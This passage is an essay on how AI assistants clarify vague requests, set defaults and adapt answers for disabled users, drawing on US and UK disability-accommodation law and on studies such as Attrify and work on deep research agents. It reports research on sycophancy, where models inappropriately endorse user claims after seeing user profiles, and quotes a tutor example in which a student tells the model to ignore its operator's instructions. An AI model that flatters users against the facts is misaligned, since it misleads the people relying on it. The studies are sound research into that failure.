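Even when users answer willingly, their words can have several meanings. A "cosy" room may be warm, small or full of cushions, and a "simple" explanation may be short, free of jargon or broken into steps. Employers get ambiguous requests too. The Third Circuit described a case in which a psychiatrist wrote that a school custodian should work at a "less stressful school". The employer dismissed the custodian without ever replying. The Seventh Circuit observed that if the employer didn't know what the custodian wanted, it could easily have called the psychiatrist.

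*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description "soft" when it allows many valid interpretations. Its system, Attrify, helps people turn descriptions such as "original" into criteria that a computer can apply to essays. To estimate how soft a description is, Attrify has a language model write ten tests for whether an essay fits it, then measures how much the tests differ in meaning. Ten tests that paraphrase each other count as roughly one interpretation, while ten unrelated tests count as ten. Attrify converts the result to a score from 0 to 100.

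At 65 or above, Attrify asks for clarification before it proposes a criterion. Between 30 and 65, it proposes one and then asks. At 30 or below, it proposes one and invites the user to suggest something else or change the topic. It uses open questions to bring up new ideas ("What aspects of these research papers make them feel novel to you?") and narrower ones to choose between meanings, such as whether "novelty" refers to a paper's methods, its field of application or its findings.

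The measure worked fairly well. In a study with 62 people, descriptions they rated as softer also drew more distinct interpretations (a correlation of 0.73), and the software's estimates correlated with the ratings about as strongly (0.74). Using the measure to guide a conversation was less successful. When 32 people tried both Attrify and an ordinary chat assistant with the same tools, their ratings of the two didn't differ significantly. From one answer to the next, softness fell 89 times and rose 85 times. As one participant added details to "strong reasoning", such as credible sources and well-integrated findings, its softness score rose from 39 to 62. Another complained that Attrify got stuck on a distinction that didn't interest them.

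A model may be able to recognize a vague word, but asking the user what it means won't necessarily make it clearer. If a user asks for something "simpler", the assistant may learn more by simplifying one paragraph and asking whether that is what she meant.

### Choosing the form of a question

An assistant can ask an open question, offer a choice, show examples or give a draft followed by one question.

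| Form | In the lease case | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What made that answer hard to use?" | Someone who knows what she needs and writes easily | She has to find the words |
| Choice with trade-offs | "One condition at a time, or a list? The list is quicker but longer." | Someone who is tired, types slowly or doesn't know the options | The right option may be missing |
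| Examples to react to | The same clause explained in two ways | Someone who can't describe what she wants but would recognize it | More to read and compare |
| Draft, then one question | The fee in one line, then "Is that enough detail?" | Someone who is short of time or may not reply | She may accept a poor draft |

Open questions work best when they are specific. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that web search users responded much more often to questions such as "who are you shopping for?" than to a general offer to tell them more about the topic. A response doesn't show that the question helped, although a question can't help if people ignore it.

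Examples and explanations can help people who can't say what they want. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 needed examples or an explanation at least once. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%. People differed in which features they needed help with, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of features to help with. However, the study counted any written preference as a success and didn't test whether people would have stood by it.

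None of the five models in the shopping test explained technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 helped simulated users find the right item 57.0% of the time when plain questions could bring out every preference, but only 27.7% of the time when some preferences required examples or explanations. An assistant can fit a short explanation into a question by stating the trade-off. For example, a user needs to know what a table and a list would each be like to use before she can sensibly choose between them.

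Choices also take less effort to answer. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), 12 people who were bored with their social media feeds talked to an AI about what else they might like. In the first round, all 12 clicked on the options it offered instead of typing. One had described opening a search box and staring at it. These people were bored rather than ill or exhausted, but a tired user probably finds an empty text box at least as discouraging. The assistant should still let her type something else, since a list covers only what its author thought of.

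Examples also help because people can be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI to draft a message, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take and hardly at all on urgency. Systems that followed participants' stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored those preferences. A user's reaction to a paragraph she has just read may therefore be better evidence than her description of the style she likes.

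But examples can also influence what people want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) is about users whose wishes become concrete only when an assistant shows them possibilities. It acknowledges that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. The assistant's examples should differ clearly from each other and shouldn't all be in its usual style.

A user with a screen reader hears text in order, so to compare two long samples she must remember the first while listening to the second. A short draft or a choice between two briefly named options is easier. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), screen reader users found that general assistants often gave them long, unstructured replies and visual instructions such as "click the button". A question like "Do you prefer the version on the left?" would be useless to them. The operator can also make questions easier to find again. The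 website in *Touching or Chatting* (2026), which its makers tested with a blind co-author, announces new replies, labels each speaker and marks every message as a heading so that users can jump between them.

### A question about the lease

The user in version A has mentioned her concussion and her trouble with walls of text. Suppose she has also said that she would leave on 30 June. The fee is $2,400, but five conditions could change it, and each takes a couple of sentences to explain. A bad question would be:

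> I'm sorry to hear about your concussion. Could you tell me when it happened, what symptoms you have and whether a doctor has diagnosed any cognitive problems? Do you find long text difficult? How would you like me to present information?

A better one would be:

> If you left on 30 June, you would pay $2,400, but five conditions could change the cost. Should I go through them one at a time, so there's less to read at once, or list all five, which is quicker?

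In the bad version, the assistant asks about the date, symptoms and diagnosis of the concussion, although the user, like the employee with the diabetes note, has already told it enough. It then asks whether she finds long text difficult, although she specifically said so. In the better version, it doesn't mention the concussion and accepts that she finds long text difficult.

"So that I can serve you better" could introduce almost any question, so it doesn't explain why the assistant is asking this one. In the better version, she can see that there are five conditions and that the assistant has to present them somehow.

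It is better to ask only how to present these five conditions, and to offer two ways with the advantage of each, so that the user can answer by typing "list". "How would you like me to present information?" leaves her to think of the options herself and seems to apply to every answer she will ever get.

In the bad version, the assistant also asks five things in one paragraph, so she has to read and write more than she should, and she learns nothing about the lease until she replies. In the better version, the assistant tells her the fee first, which is useful even if she stops there. She may also reject both options and write "just tell me which ones apply to me". The assistant should then do that, even though it didn't offer to.

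## Setting defaults and letting users change them

The better question about the lease settled only whether the user would get the five conditions one at a time or in a list. The assistant had already decided to put the fee first, write in full sentences, leave out the clause numbers and use everyday words instead of the landlord's. Those were defaults, the choices an assistant makes when nobody has said otherwise. A short answer about a lease can involve twenty such choices. If the assistant asked about each one and every reply took a minute, the user would spend twenty minutes replying before she learned what it costs to leave.

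An assistant can't ask about everything, and most users won't mention their needs themselves, so most will only ever get the default answer. Many employees don't disclose a disability at work, and someone who asks a chatbot a single question has even less reason to explain how she reads.

### In advance or on request

A library with a ramp is accessible to people who can't climb its steps. If it has no ramp, but a librarian brings a book down to someone who rings the bell, the library has accommodated that person. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the international disability convention, treats these as separate duties in its General Comment No. 6 (2018). Accessibility is owed in advance to disabled people as a group, whether or not anyone has asked, while reasonable accommodation is owed to an individual from the moment she needs it. The interactive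 process is part of the second duty. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes both a duty to adjust for individuals and a duty to plan ahead for disabled people in general. An employer must make adjustments for a particular employee or applicant, but only if it knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the disability. A service provider, such as a shop or a bank, must take reasonable steps before any disabled person arrives, which is why lawyers call its duty anticipatory. It has to consider the needs of broad groups, such as people who can't see a screen, but doesn't have to foresee every individual's needs.

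The difference makes sense because an employer knows its staff and can talk to them on any working day, while a shop doesn't know who will come tomorrow. A customer who can't get through the door will probably go elsewhere without telling the shop. An assistant is in much the same position as the shop, so the British duty on services is a better model for its defaults than American employment law. A company that offers a chat assistant to the British public may well be a service provider under the Act, although it is unclear how far the duty would apply to the layout of an answer.

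Planning well for people's needs in advance means fewer of them have to ask for changes, but some still will, and a uniform rule may then need an exception. Some American employers have a "no-fault" leave policy, under which anyone who has been on leave for a set period automatically loses their job, whatever the reason. The policy treats everyone alike, but the EEOC doesn't accept that as a reason to refuse a disabled employee more unpaid leave when she needs it as an accommodation. The employer must grant it unless another accommodation would let her do the job or the extra leave would cause undue hardship. The employer can still apply the limit to everyone else. Similarly, an employer that forbids eating at workstations must let an employee with diabetes keep juice or a candy bar within reach, unless this would cause undue hardship.

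Making an exception to one rule may not be enough if another rule penalizes the person for using it. In one of the EEOC's examples, a salesperson takes five months' leave as an accommodation. Her company automatically dismisses anyone whose yearly sales fall more than 25% below the median, and it dismisses her without considering her absence. The EEOC treats this as retaliation and as a denial of the accommodation. An operator could accidentally do something similar with a daily message limit. A user who gets a twelve-step guide one step at a time sends about twelve messages where others send one, so she will reach the limit much sooner.

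### The average user

OpenAI's assumption that users want what an "average, reasonable human being" would want is a very general default. The October 2025 *Model Spec* also sets two kinds of more specific default, one easier to change than the other. Context can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing even without mentioning swearing. A user-level default changes only when the user or developer explicitly changes it.

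OpenAI treats tone and style as guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which it said in March 2026 "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". This division is useful for deciding what an assistant should adjust without being asked. If a user mentions that she is exhausted, the assistant should give her a shorter answer, but not a less accurate one.

OpenAI writes down defaults mainly to make its models' behavior predictable. Someone who asks for code, for example, may want an explanation or just something that runs. A model could in theory work out the right choice from general principles every time, but OpenAI considers this impractical and thinks it would make the model less predictable. With a stated default, people know what to expect and don't have to write out their instructions for each request. A model that assumes average preferences also interrupts them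 less.

OpenAI has since written down fewer of these defaults. The 29 October 2026 revision of its Model Spec dropped most of the detailed style rules. Citing the changelog, Cornelißen reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the revision leaves style more to users' preferences. It also adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override, and that the model should adjust to what it knows of a user without generalizing too far.

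After a rule about length is deleted from the document, a model still has a usual answer length, which comes from training. The new text may be better for users who say what they like, but those who say nothing still get a default and are less likely to find it written down anywhere.

An average person is also rarer than the phrase suggests. Suppose that a default suits 90% of people on each of ten choices, such as length, vocabulary and layout, and that the choices are independent. The share of people suited by all ten is:

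0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Most of the mismatches are trivial, since someone who prefers slightly shorter paragraphs can still read longer ones. The serious harm is to the few people who can't use the answer because of one of the ten choices, and they barely affect an average taken over all users.

### Overriding a default one doesn't know about

OpenAI would presumably reply to this objection that users can override the defaults. For some people, that fully answers it. The user in version B wrote "shorter please" and got a shorter answer, which is much easier than getting a new chair from an employer.

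To do this, however, a user has to realize that the answer could be different, know what to ask for, and take the trouble to ask. Consider again the 50 users in a thousand who get lost in long instructions. If 60% of them realize that the assistant could present the steps differently, 70% of those can say how, and 80% of those actually do (all invented figures), the number who get help is:

50 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 17

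None of the three percentages is especially low, yet 33 people put up with the default or leave. Because hints also override guidelines, the assistant may help a few of them. But it can't distinguish a struggling user who gives no hint from a happy one, because both send the same message.

An operator can misread how often users change a setting. If 2% ever change it, the other 98% may be content, or most of them may never have found it. The operator would learn more by asking a few people to make the change and watching where they get stuck.

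Being able to change a default helps users least when the default leaves information out. A user can see that a table is too wide for her phone. But if the assistant mentions only two of the five conditions in her lease to keep the answer short, she has no reason to ask about the other three.

### What research agents assume

Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations, so a wrong assumption at the start can waste much of that work. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how these agents handle incomplete questions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They first had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks and reword each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 reworded questions, the final version added something missing from the first. Of these 176, 45% added a limit on scope, such as a place or period, 37% a precise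 technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. The researchers were asking about their own work, but they supplied these details only after reading an answer that didn't satisfy them.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets and gave both the complete and shortened questions to three agents. The table shows the results of removing all these details at once. The ranges cover the three test sets. Loss of quality is how much less well the report met the needs expressed in the complete question, as graded by another model.

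| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 36–63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 26–65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40–60% |

Design partly explains the low rates of asking. DR Tulu doesn't support a conversation of several turns, so users can't answer its questions, and the agents' instructions didn't mention that a query might be incomplete. Still, the most common response by far was to carry on as if nothing were missing. The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's words and, in most cases, more on what the models had learned in training, so in effect the models supplied their own defaults.

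One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report dealt largely with bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about a skin disease, the report still discussed moderate and severe cases, and its score stayed at 1.0. A default like this works well for people with the usual case.

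People whose case is unusual get little warning that a default doesn't fit them. Where Wen and colleagues could measure it, the share of cited sources that supported the report's claims did not fall significantly, even for the least complete questions. A report can therefore be just as well sourced when it covers the wrong patients.

Removing preferences did less harm than removing scope or terminology, and in five of nine comparisons the effect was not statistically significant. But the scores mainly reflect what a report covers, so a report could score well in a form that its reader can't get through. One of the test sets also had only 27 questions with a preference to remove. For both reasons, the results are weak evidence that format hardly matters.

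Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from unaware agents in three of the four conditions. Stating the assumption may not have caused this, because the agents probably noticed the larger gaps and missed the smaller ones, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The experiment also had no user who could read the assumption and correct it, and in the lease example that correction was the whole advantage of stating one.

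### Success as the user would define it

The tests of research agents measured success against the question the user would have asked if she had remembered everything. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for blind and visually impaired people even a complete question is not enough, because developers define success with sighted users in mind. They reviewed 417 publications and extracted 778 tasks, from reading a menu to crossing a road. In their view, developers usually assume that a user can check the result, that mistakes are visible and reversible, and that she and the agent can see the same things. These assumptions act as defaults that users can't turn off in the settings.

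Hu and colleagues propose "accessibility alignment", a fit between how an agent behaves, how developers evaluate it, and the abilities and circumstances of the people it assists. It has four dimensions:

- Goal alignment concerns what counts as success. Arriving somewhere is not a success if the route included an unsafe crossing.
- Interaction alignment concerns how the agent communicates, for instance in short instructions with landmarks that a person can find without sight.
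- Risk alignment requires the agent to become more cautious as it becomes less certain, by asking for another photograph, pausing or declining to act.
- Lifecycle alignment concerns what happens after release, when routines and devices change and errors can accumulate unnoticed.

Hu and colleagues' example of a medicine label shows why the definition of success matters. A program that reads 199 of 200 words correctly is 99.5% accurate, but the word it gets wrong could be the dose. A sighted user might catch the mistake by glancing at the label, but a blind user may have no way to check, so the same error rate is more dangerous for her. The researchers would instead measure accuracy on the critical fields and how often the program reports that it can't read one.

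Hu and colleagues dispute the view that more capable general-purpose agents will solve these problems without special effort. They argue that developers usually measure general ability under average conditions, and that a more confident agent can be worse for someone who can't detect its errors. The second point is persuasive as a warning, but they didn't test it. Some of the failures they cite come from GPT-4o, which is long out of date, and a model that misreads fewer labels does help blind users. Their point about measurement is stronger, because developers still have to choose what to measure even as models improve.

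Accessibility can depend on an agent's decisions as well as its interface. If an agent books a ride to an unverified address, a better screen reader won't help, because the mistake was in the decision to book. Others say that accessibility is a matter for interface designers, which may be true of problems such as a button without a label.

The paper covers only blind and visually impaired people, and its list of tasks comes from published research, so the list may not match what they need day to day. It recommends keeping defaults conservative and letting users relax them through explicit settings. Conservative defaults suit a road crossing, but a blind user choosing a film doesn't need an agent that keeps pausing for confirmation. Hu and colleagues themselves count needless questions in low-risk tasks as a failure.

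### Choosing a default

An operator can test a default by asking who is harmed if it is wrong, whether they can tell that it is wrong, how many steps they need to change it, and whether a form that works for more people has any drawback for the others. The table applies these questions to four possible defaults for answers about a lease.

| Default | Who is harmed if it is wrong | Can they see it? | Steps to change it | A form that works for more people, and its cost |
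|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long paragraph | People who lose their place in dense text | Yes | One message | Fee first, then short lines; almost no cost |
| A wide table of fees by month | People with a phone or a screen reader | Usually | One message | A list; slower for comparing months |
| Leaving out rare conditions | Anyone to whom one applies | No | None available to someone who doesn't know | A line that says more exist; a few seconds |
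| Everyday words for legal terms | Someone who has to quote the lease to her landlord | Sometimes not until she writes to the landlord | One message | Both terms at first mention; a few words |

Putting the fee first and the conditions in short lines, instead of using one long paragraph, helps people who struggle with dense text and disadvantages hardly anyone else. The operator should make that change for everyone without waiting for requests.

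The assistant can leave out the details of rare conditions, but it has to tell the user that it has done so, for example with "three other conditions rarely apply; ask if you'd like them". Otherwise, a user to whom one of them applies will plan around the wrong fee and have no reason to question it.

Showing the fees in a table helps some users but hinders others. Suppose that, among a thousand users, a table saves 900 of them 5 seconds each, while a list saves 40 others 3 minutes each. The table saves 75 minutes in total and the list saves 120, so the list is the better default. Even if the totals were equal, the list would be preferable, because a close choice should favor the people who would find the default hardest to change. A sighted user who wants a table can usually picture one and ask for it, but someone whose screen reader has just read out thirty numbers without their headings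 may not know what went wrong.

"One message" in the table is also the best case, because it assumes that the user knows she can ask and has the words to do so. If she has to find a setting three menus down, with a screen reader that announces every item on the way, the operator should count each of those steps. If she has to ask again in every conversation, the operator should count each request. The assistant can spare her this by remembering her preference, but that preference then becomes a default, which can also be wrong.

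Everyday words are a sensible default for most people who ask what a lease means, and giving the legal term once adds very little for them to read. For example, an assistant could write "the fee for leaving early (called a 'surrender premium' in the lease)". This would serve both a tenant who only wants to know the amount and one who needs the term to write to her landlord.

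## Agreeing on an adjustment when wishes and limits conflict

Most requests for a different kind of answer cause no conflict. If a tenant wants a list instead of a table, the assistant can write a list. But if a user asks for an answer that would leave out something she needs, or for something the operator doesn't allow, she and the assistant have to agree on an alternative. Employers and employees often face the same problem after they identify a limitation, because the employee wants one remedy and the employer prefers another.

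### Who chooses at work

The EEOC expects an employer to give the employee's preference "primary consideration". The employer may suggest alternatives and discuss with her whether they would work. The option it chooses must be effective, meaning that it removes the barrier and gives her an equal opportunity to do the job. If several options are effective, the employer makes the final choice and may pick the cheapest or easiest without showing that the others would cause undue hardship.

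Two of the EEOC's cases show why it matters whether an adjustment is effective. In one, an employee with a severe learning disability has great difficulty reading his supervisor's detailed memos but understands speech easily. He asks for a computer that can read emailed memos aloud. The supervisor asks whether tape recordings would work, and the employee agrees that they would, so the employer may provide a tape recorder instead.

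In the other, an attorney with a severe vision disability asks for someone to read documents to her so she can get through a lot of material efficiently. Her employer thinks a reader would be too expensive and gives her a print magnifier instead. She can read with it, but too slowly to match her colleagues' performance or compete equally for promotion. The EEOC considers the magnifier ineffective, so the employer would have to provide the reader unless it could show undue hardship.

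The supervisor found out that recordings would work by asking the person who would listen to them. The attorney's case sets a fairly high standard, since being able to read the page wasn't enough. If an assistant gives a blind user a wide table, and her screen reader can read out every cell but she needs ten minutes to find one fee, the assistant is making the same mistake as the attorney's employer.

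An employee may also refuse an accommodation, but if she can't perform an essential function without it, she may no longer be qualified for the job.

### Giving the user the last word

The employer has the final choice largely because it must pay for the accommodation and organize the work around it. An operator pays almost nothing extra for a list instead of a table, and the user has to read the result. It therefore makes sense for assistants to reverse the rule and let the user choose among effective options.

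Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already does something like this. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation. According to Lawfare, which quotes the prompt, Claude should always comply if a person explicitly asks for no bullet points, headers or bold text. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", according to The Decoder.

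The user is also the better judge of whether an option works, because a chat assistant can't watch them read. An employer, by contrast, can see how many documents an attorney gets through in a day.

One objection is that people can be wrong about what they want, as the study of AI writing assistance found. This matters less when the choice is easy to undo, such as using a list or a table.

A better objection is that she hasn't read the lease, so she can't judge what a short answer leaves out. She should therefore have the final say on the form of the answer, while the assistant remains responsible for keeping the content she needs.

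Users of an AI assistant should also have the right to refuse an adjustment. Someone who has mentioned her dyslexia and still wants the full text should get it. Unlike an employee, she doesn't risk her job by refusing, and the worst result is an answer that takes her longer to read. But she can only refuse an adjustment she knows about, so an assistant that simplifies an explanation should say so.

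### What the user can't choose

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own fixed rules at the top and the operator's instructions above the user's. In one example from its October 2025 *Model Spec*, an operator has set up a math tutor to give a ninth-grade student hints but no solutions. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should offer to work through the problem together and ask the student for an idea for the first equation. The operator's limit rules out solutions but leaves the form of the hints almost entirely open, so a student who loses track could still get smaller hints, one at a time.

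Most of OpenAI's fixed rules are meant to prevent serious harm, and neither users nor operators can lift them. Money and time seldom limit the form of an answer, but they do when an agent spends the user's money or works for hours. Other people's needs can also be a limit. If a user asks an assistant to cut her office's shared safety checklist to three lines, her colleagues may still need the rest, so the assistant should make her a separate short copy.

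An employer needn't lower a production standard for an employee with a disability, but it may have to provide an accommodation that helps her meet it. Accuracy is the closest counterpart for an assistant, and it limits nearly every adjustment. The assistant shouldn't make an answer less true because the user finds it hard to read, but should look for a form she can take in.

An answer's form can affect its truthfulness, because every short answer leaves something out. OpenAI's rule against lying prohibits deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A short answer may therefore leave out anything that wouldn't change what the user believes or does. When there are many details, the assistant should give the main points first and offer the rest.

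The rule is a default that users can override with an explicit request, such as asking for invented statistics for a satirical article, but asking the assistant to "keep it short" does not override it.

### Adjusting and flattering

An assistant that gives users the final say on form could end up giving them the final say on facts, which researchers call sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right, for instance when her claim is true or her preference is genuine. They count agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the assistant endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. By that standard, an assistant can give short answers to someone who likes them, but it would be sycophantic to tell a worried tenant that she can safely stop paying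 rent because that is what she hopes to hear.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether information about the user makes models more sycophantic. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional person. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text doesn't explain the result. When a long conversation about math, science and coding separated the profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

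The people were fictional and the messages were written to tempt the models into flattery, so these figures show how easily the models can be swayed, not how often they flatter real users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models descriptions of ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

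Giving the models a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The newer GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Giving the first three models the full conversations raised the rate by only 12, 2 and 4 points, although the conversations contained everything the profiles were based on. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information.

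If they are right, operators should word such instructions carefully. "Personalize your answer" could mean changing the layout or the verdict, while "put the conclusion first and give one step per message" can only sensibly apply to the layout. Neither experiment tested profiles containing only needs of this kind, so it is only a reasonable guess that such profiles would do less harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarizing them differently, when a task calls for correction or disagreement. An operator could do that and still keep a user's preference for short lines.

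Developers can also unintentionally train a model to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favored the opposite values. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap went in both directions. Still, a developer who wants to reward an assistant for accommodating its users should read the grading criteria before training on them.

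*OP-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for assistants with memory, includes another kind of sycophancy, in which the assistant confirms a memory that isn't in its records. If a tenant writes "you told me last week there was no penalty" and the assistant has no record of this, it should say so.

OpenAI's rule is that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. This gives a simple way to tell adjusting an answer from flattering the user. If one tenant asks for a table and another asks for a short paragraph, and both would learn the same fee and deadline, the assistant has only adjusted its answer.

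### When the answer is no

When an assistant can't do what a user asks, it should first state the limit so that she doesn't waste time rewording the request. OpenAI wants its models to be explicit about any instruction they can't fulfill and then follow the rest. If the operator has made its rules confidential, the assistant can at least tell her that it can't help with this here.

The assistant should then find out what the request was meant to achieve, unless that is obvious. In another of OpenAI's examples, an operator allows a library assistant to reproduce any book in full, and a user asks for the whole text of a story about four clever bunnies. OpenAI's rule on creators' rights outranks the operator's permission, so the assistant declines and offers a summary, a list of characters or an analysis of the themes instead. Those would help a student writing a book report, but not a father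 who wanted a bedtime story for his daughter. If the assistant had asked what the text was for, it could have written her a new story about rabbits.

An assistant should offer an alternative only if it serves the user's purpose. If none does, the assistant should say so plainly. OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who orders a car salesbot to sell a car for $1 is "Sorry, I can't do that." The Third Circuit likewise requires nothing more of an employer that has looked for an accommodation and found none. A plain refusal also lets the user look elsewhere sooner than a string of unsuitable offers would.

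Sometimes the assistant could do what the user asks but thinks it's a bad idea. OpenAI wants it to mention the concern briefly and, once the user understands it, to respect her decision. So it shouldn't repeat the warning in every later answer.

### Agreeing on terms before acting

An agent that books flights or sends letters has to reach agreement with the user earlier, because she may not be able to undo what it does. For such work, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", a shared understanding of which parts of the task the agent may pursue, how much money, time and access to data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. The scope expires after a set time, and the agent then stops until the user confirms a new one.

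In OpenAI's example of the business trip to London, the assistant proposes such terms before it books anything. They include non-stop flights from San Francisco, the $4,000 limit, three nights near Canary Wharf, where the user has her meetings, and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations. The assistant then asks for corrections or other preferences.

The assistant makes the first offer in this negotiation, so the user doesn't have to think of all the terms herself. She can change any of them before the assistant spends money. A user who can't sit still for a ten-hour flight might reply that she needs a stopover. If she also needs a hotel without stairs and the assistant can't find one within the budget, it has to consult her again. OpenAI doesn't let the assistant exceed the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in her best interest.

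However, the proposed terms in the example suit an average business traveler, and the closing question is so general that a user might not think of stairs until she reaches the hotel. The assistant could ask everybody a better question, such as "Do you need anything particular from the flight or the hotel, such as step-free access?"

### When an employer sets up the assistant

OpenAI gives operators broad latitude partly because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. This makes sense for a shop's chatbot, since an annoyed customer can go to another shop, but it doesn't help an employee who must use the assistant her company chose.

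For *The Accessibility Paradox*, Marathe and Piper (2025) interviewed 20 blind and low-vision people who had worked at technology companies in the United States. One, a senior data scientist, waited six months for approval to use a screen reader. Another, a head of accessibility, waited nine to twelve months while a company reviewed a piece of software for security and privacy, and wasn't allowed to try it in the meantime.

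The EEOC would expect more urgency. In one of its examples, a blind employee's equipment takes three months to arrive because only one company sells it. Her employer has done nothing wrong, since it ordered the equipment as fast as it could and told her about the delay, but she and her employer should work out how she can do her job until it arrives.

Standard procedures had some advantages. The data scientist fought for a long time to get the screen reader onto the company's approved list, but after that the next blind engineer could simply install it.

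Other accommodations got the work done but left the employee worse off. One team held discussions on an online whiteboard where people posted anonymous notes. A blind manager couldn't post with a screen reader, so colleagues suggested sending the notes to whoever was running the meeting, which meant only the blind manager's comments had a name attached. When another worker asked human resources for an accommodation, the company had the worker's manager join one of the worker's accounts as the more senior person, which felt like a demotion. A company could easily record both as successes. One interviewee wondered whether blind employees ever give honest feedback, given how much income they would lose if they lost their jobs.

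Marathe and Piper found participants through their own network and through other participants, and 12 of the 20 worked in accessibility. They didn't interview the employers. The study therefore shows how accommodations can go wrong, but not how often they do.

An employer should let each employee change the length and layout of the assistant's answers without approval, because these seldom pose a security risk. Setting one format for all staff repeats the mistake of the slow software reviews, with less excuse. If supervisors can read the conversations, an employee who asks for shorter steps also discloses a need to them, and some employees won't ask. The employer should tell staff who can see these requests and keep the requests out of performance reviews. The assistant should be slow to suggest that a colleague take over the part of a task an employee can't access, since this may take away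 her privacy or her control over her own work.

The ADA also applies directly here, because it binds the employer whatever software it buys. In one EEOC example, an employer upgrades its computers and must then provide new adaptive equipment for a blind employee, unless this would cause undue hardship. Phoning him with his messages would probably not be enough when everyone else uses email. In another example, a company hires an outside firm to train its staff, and the firm refuses to supply materials in braille. The company must still provide them unless this would cause undue hardship. An employer that requires its staff to use an AI assistant therefore probably couldn't avoid its duty by blaming the vendor if the assistant didn't work with a screen reader.

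### One sentence about the lease

In version B, the user wrote only "shorter please". Suppose the assistant has cut its answer to six short lines, and she now writes "one sentence". The fee for leaving on 30 June is still $2,400, and four of the five conditions do not apply to her. The fifth is a penalty clause under which she would owe another $3,000 if her landlord received her written notice after 1 May, if she sent it by email, or if she still owed rent on the day she left.

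"Leaving on 30 June costs $2,400" is one sentence, but it would leave out $3,000 that she still has time to avoid. The assistant could pack the whole clause into a single sentence of about forty words, which would be what she literally asked for and probably harder to read than the six lines. It doesn't know why she wants one sentence, so it tells her the most important facts and asks:

> Leaving on 30 June costs $2,400, but a penalty clause could add $3,000. I can't also explain how to avoid the penalty in one short sentence. What do you need the sentence for?

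She answers that she has to text the amount to her brother, who is lending her the money. He needs to know how much she may have to borrow, and only she needs the rules about notice and rent. The assistant can now give her exactly what she asked for:

> You could send your brother this message: "Leaving will cost me $2,400, or $5,400 if I have to pay a penalty." You can avoid the penalty by posting your notice so that it arrives by 1 May and paying any rent you owe before you leave.

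If she had instead answered that she was too tired to read more than a line, the assistant could have given her one rule per message, starting with the 1 May deadline in case she stopped there. If she had replied "I know about the penalty, just give me the fee", it should have written "$2,400 without the penalty" and said no more about the penalty.

But if she had wanted to promise her brother in the text that leaving would cost $2,400 whatever happened, the assistant should have declined to write that, because he would be using a false figure to decide how much to lend. It could have offered "I expect it to cost $2,400, but it could be more" instead.

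## Checking that the adjustment works and remembering it

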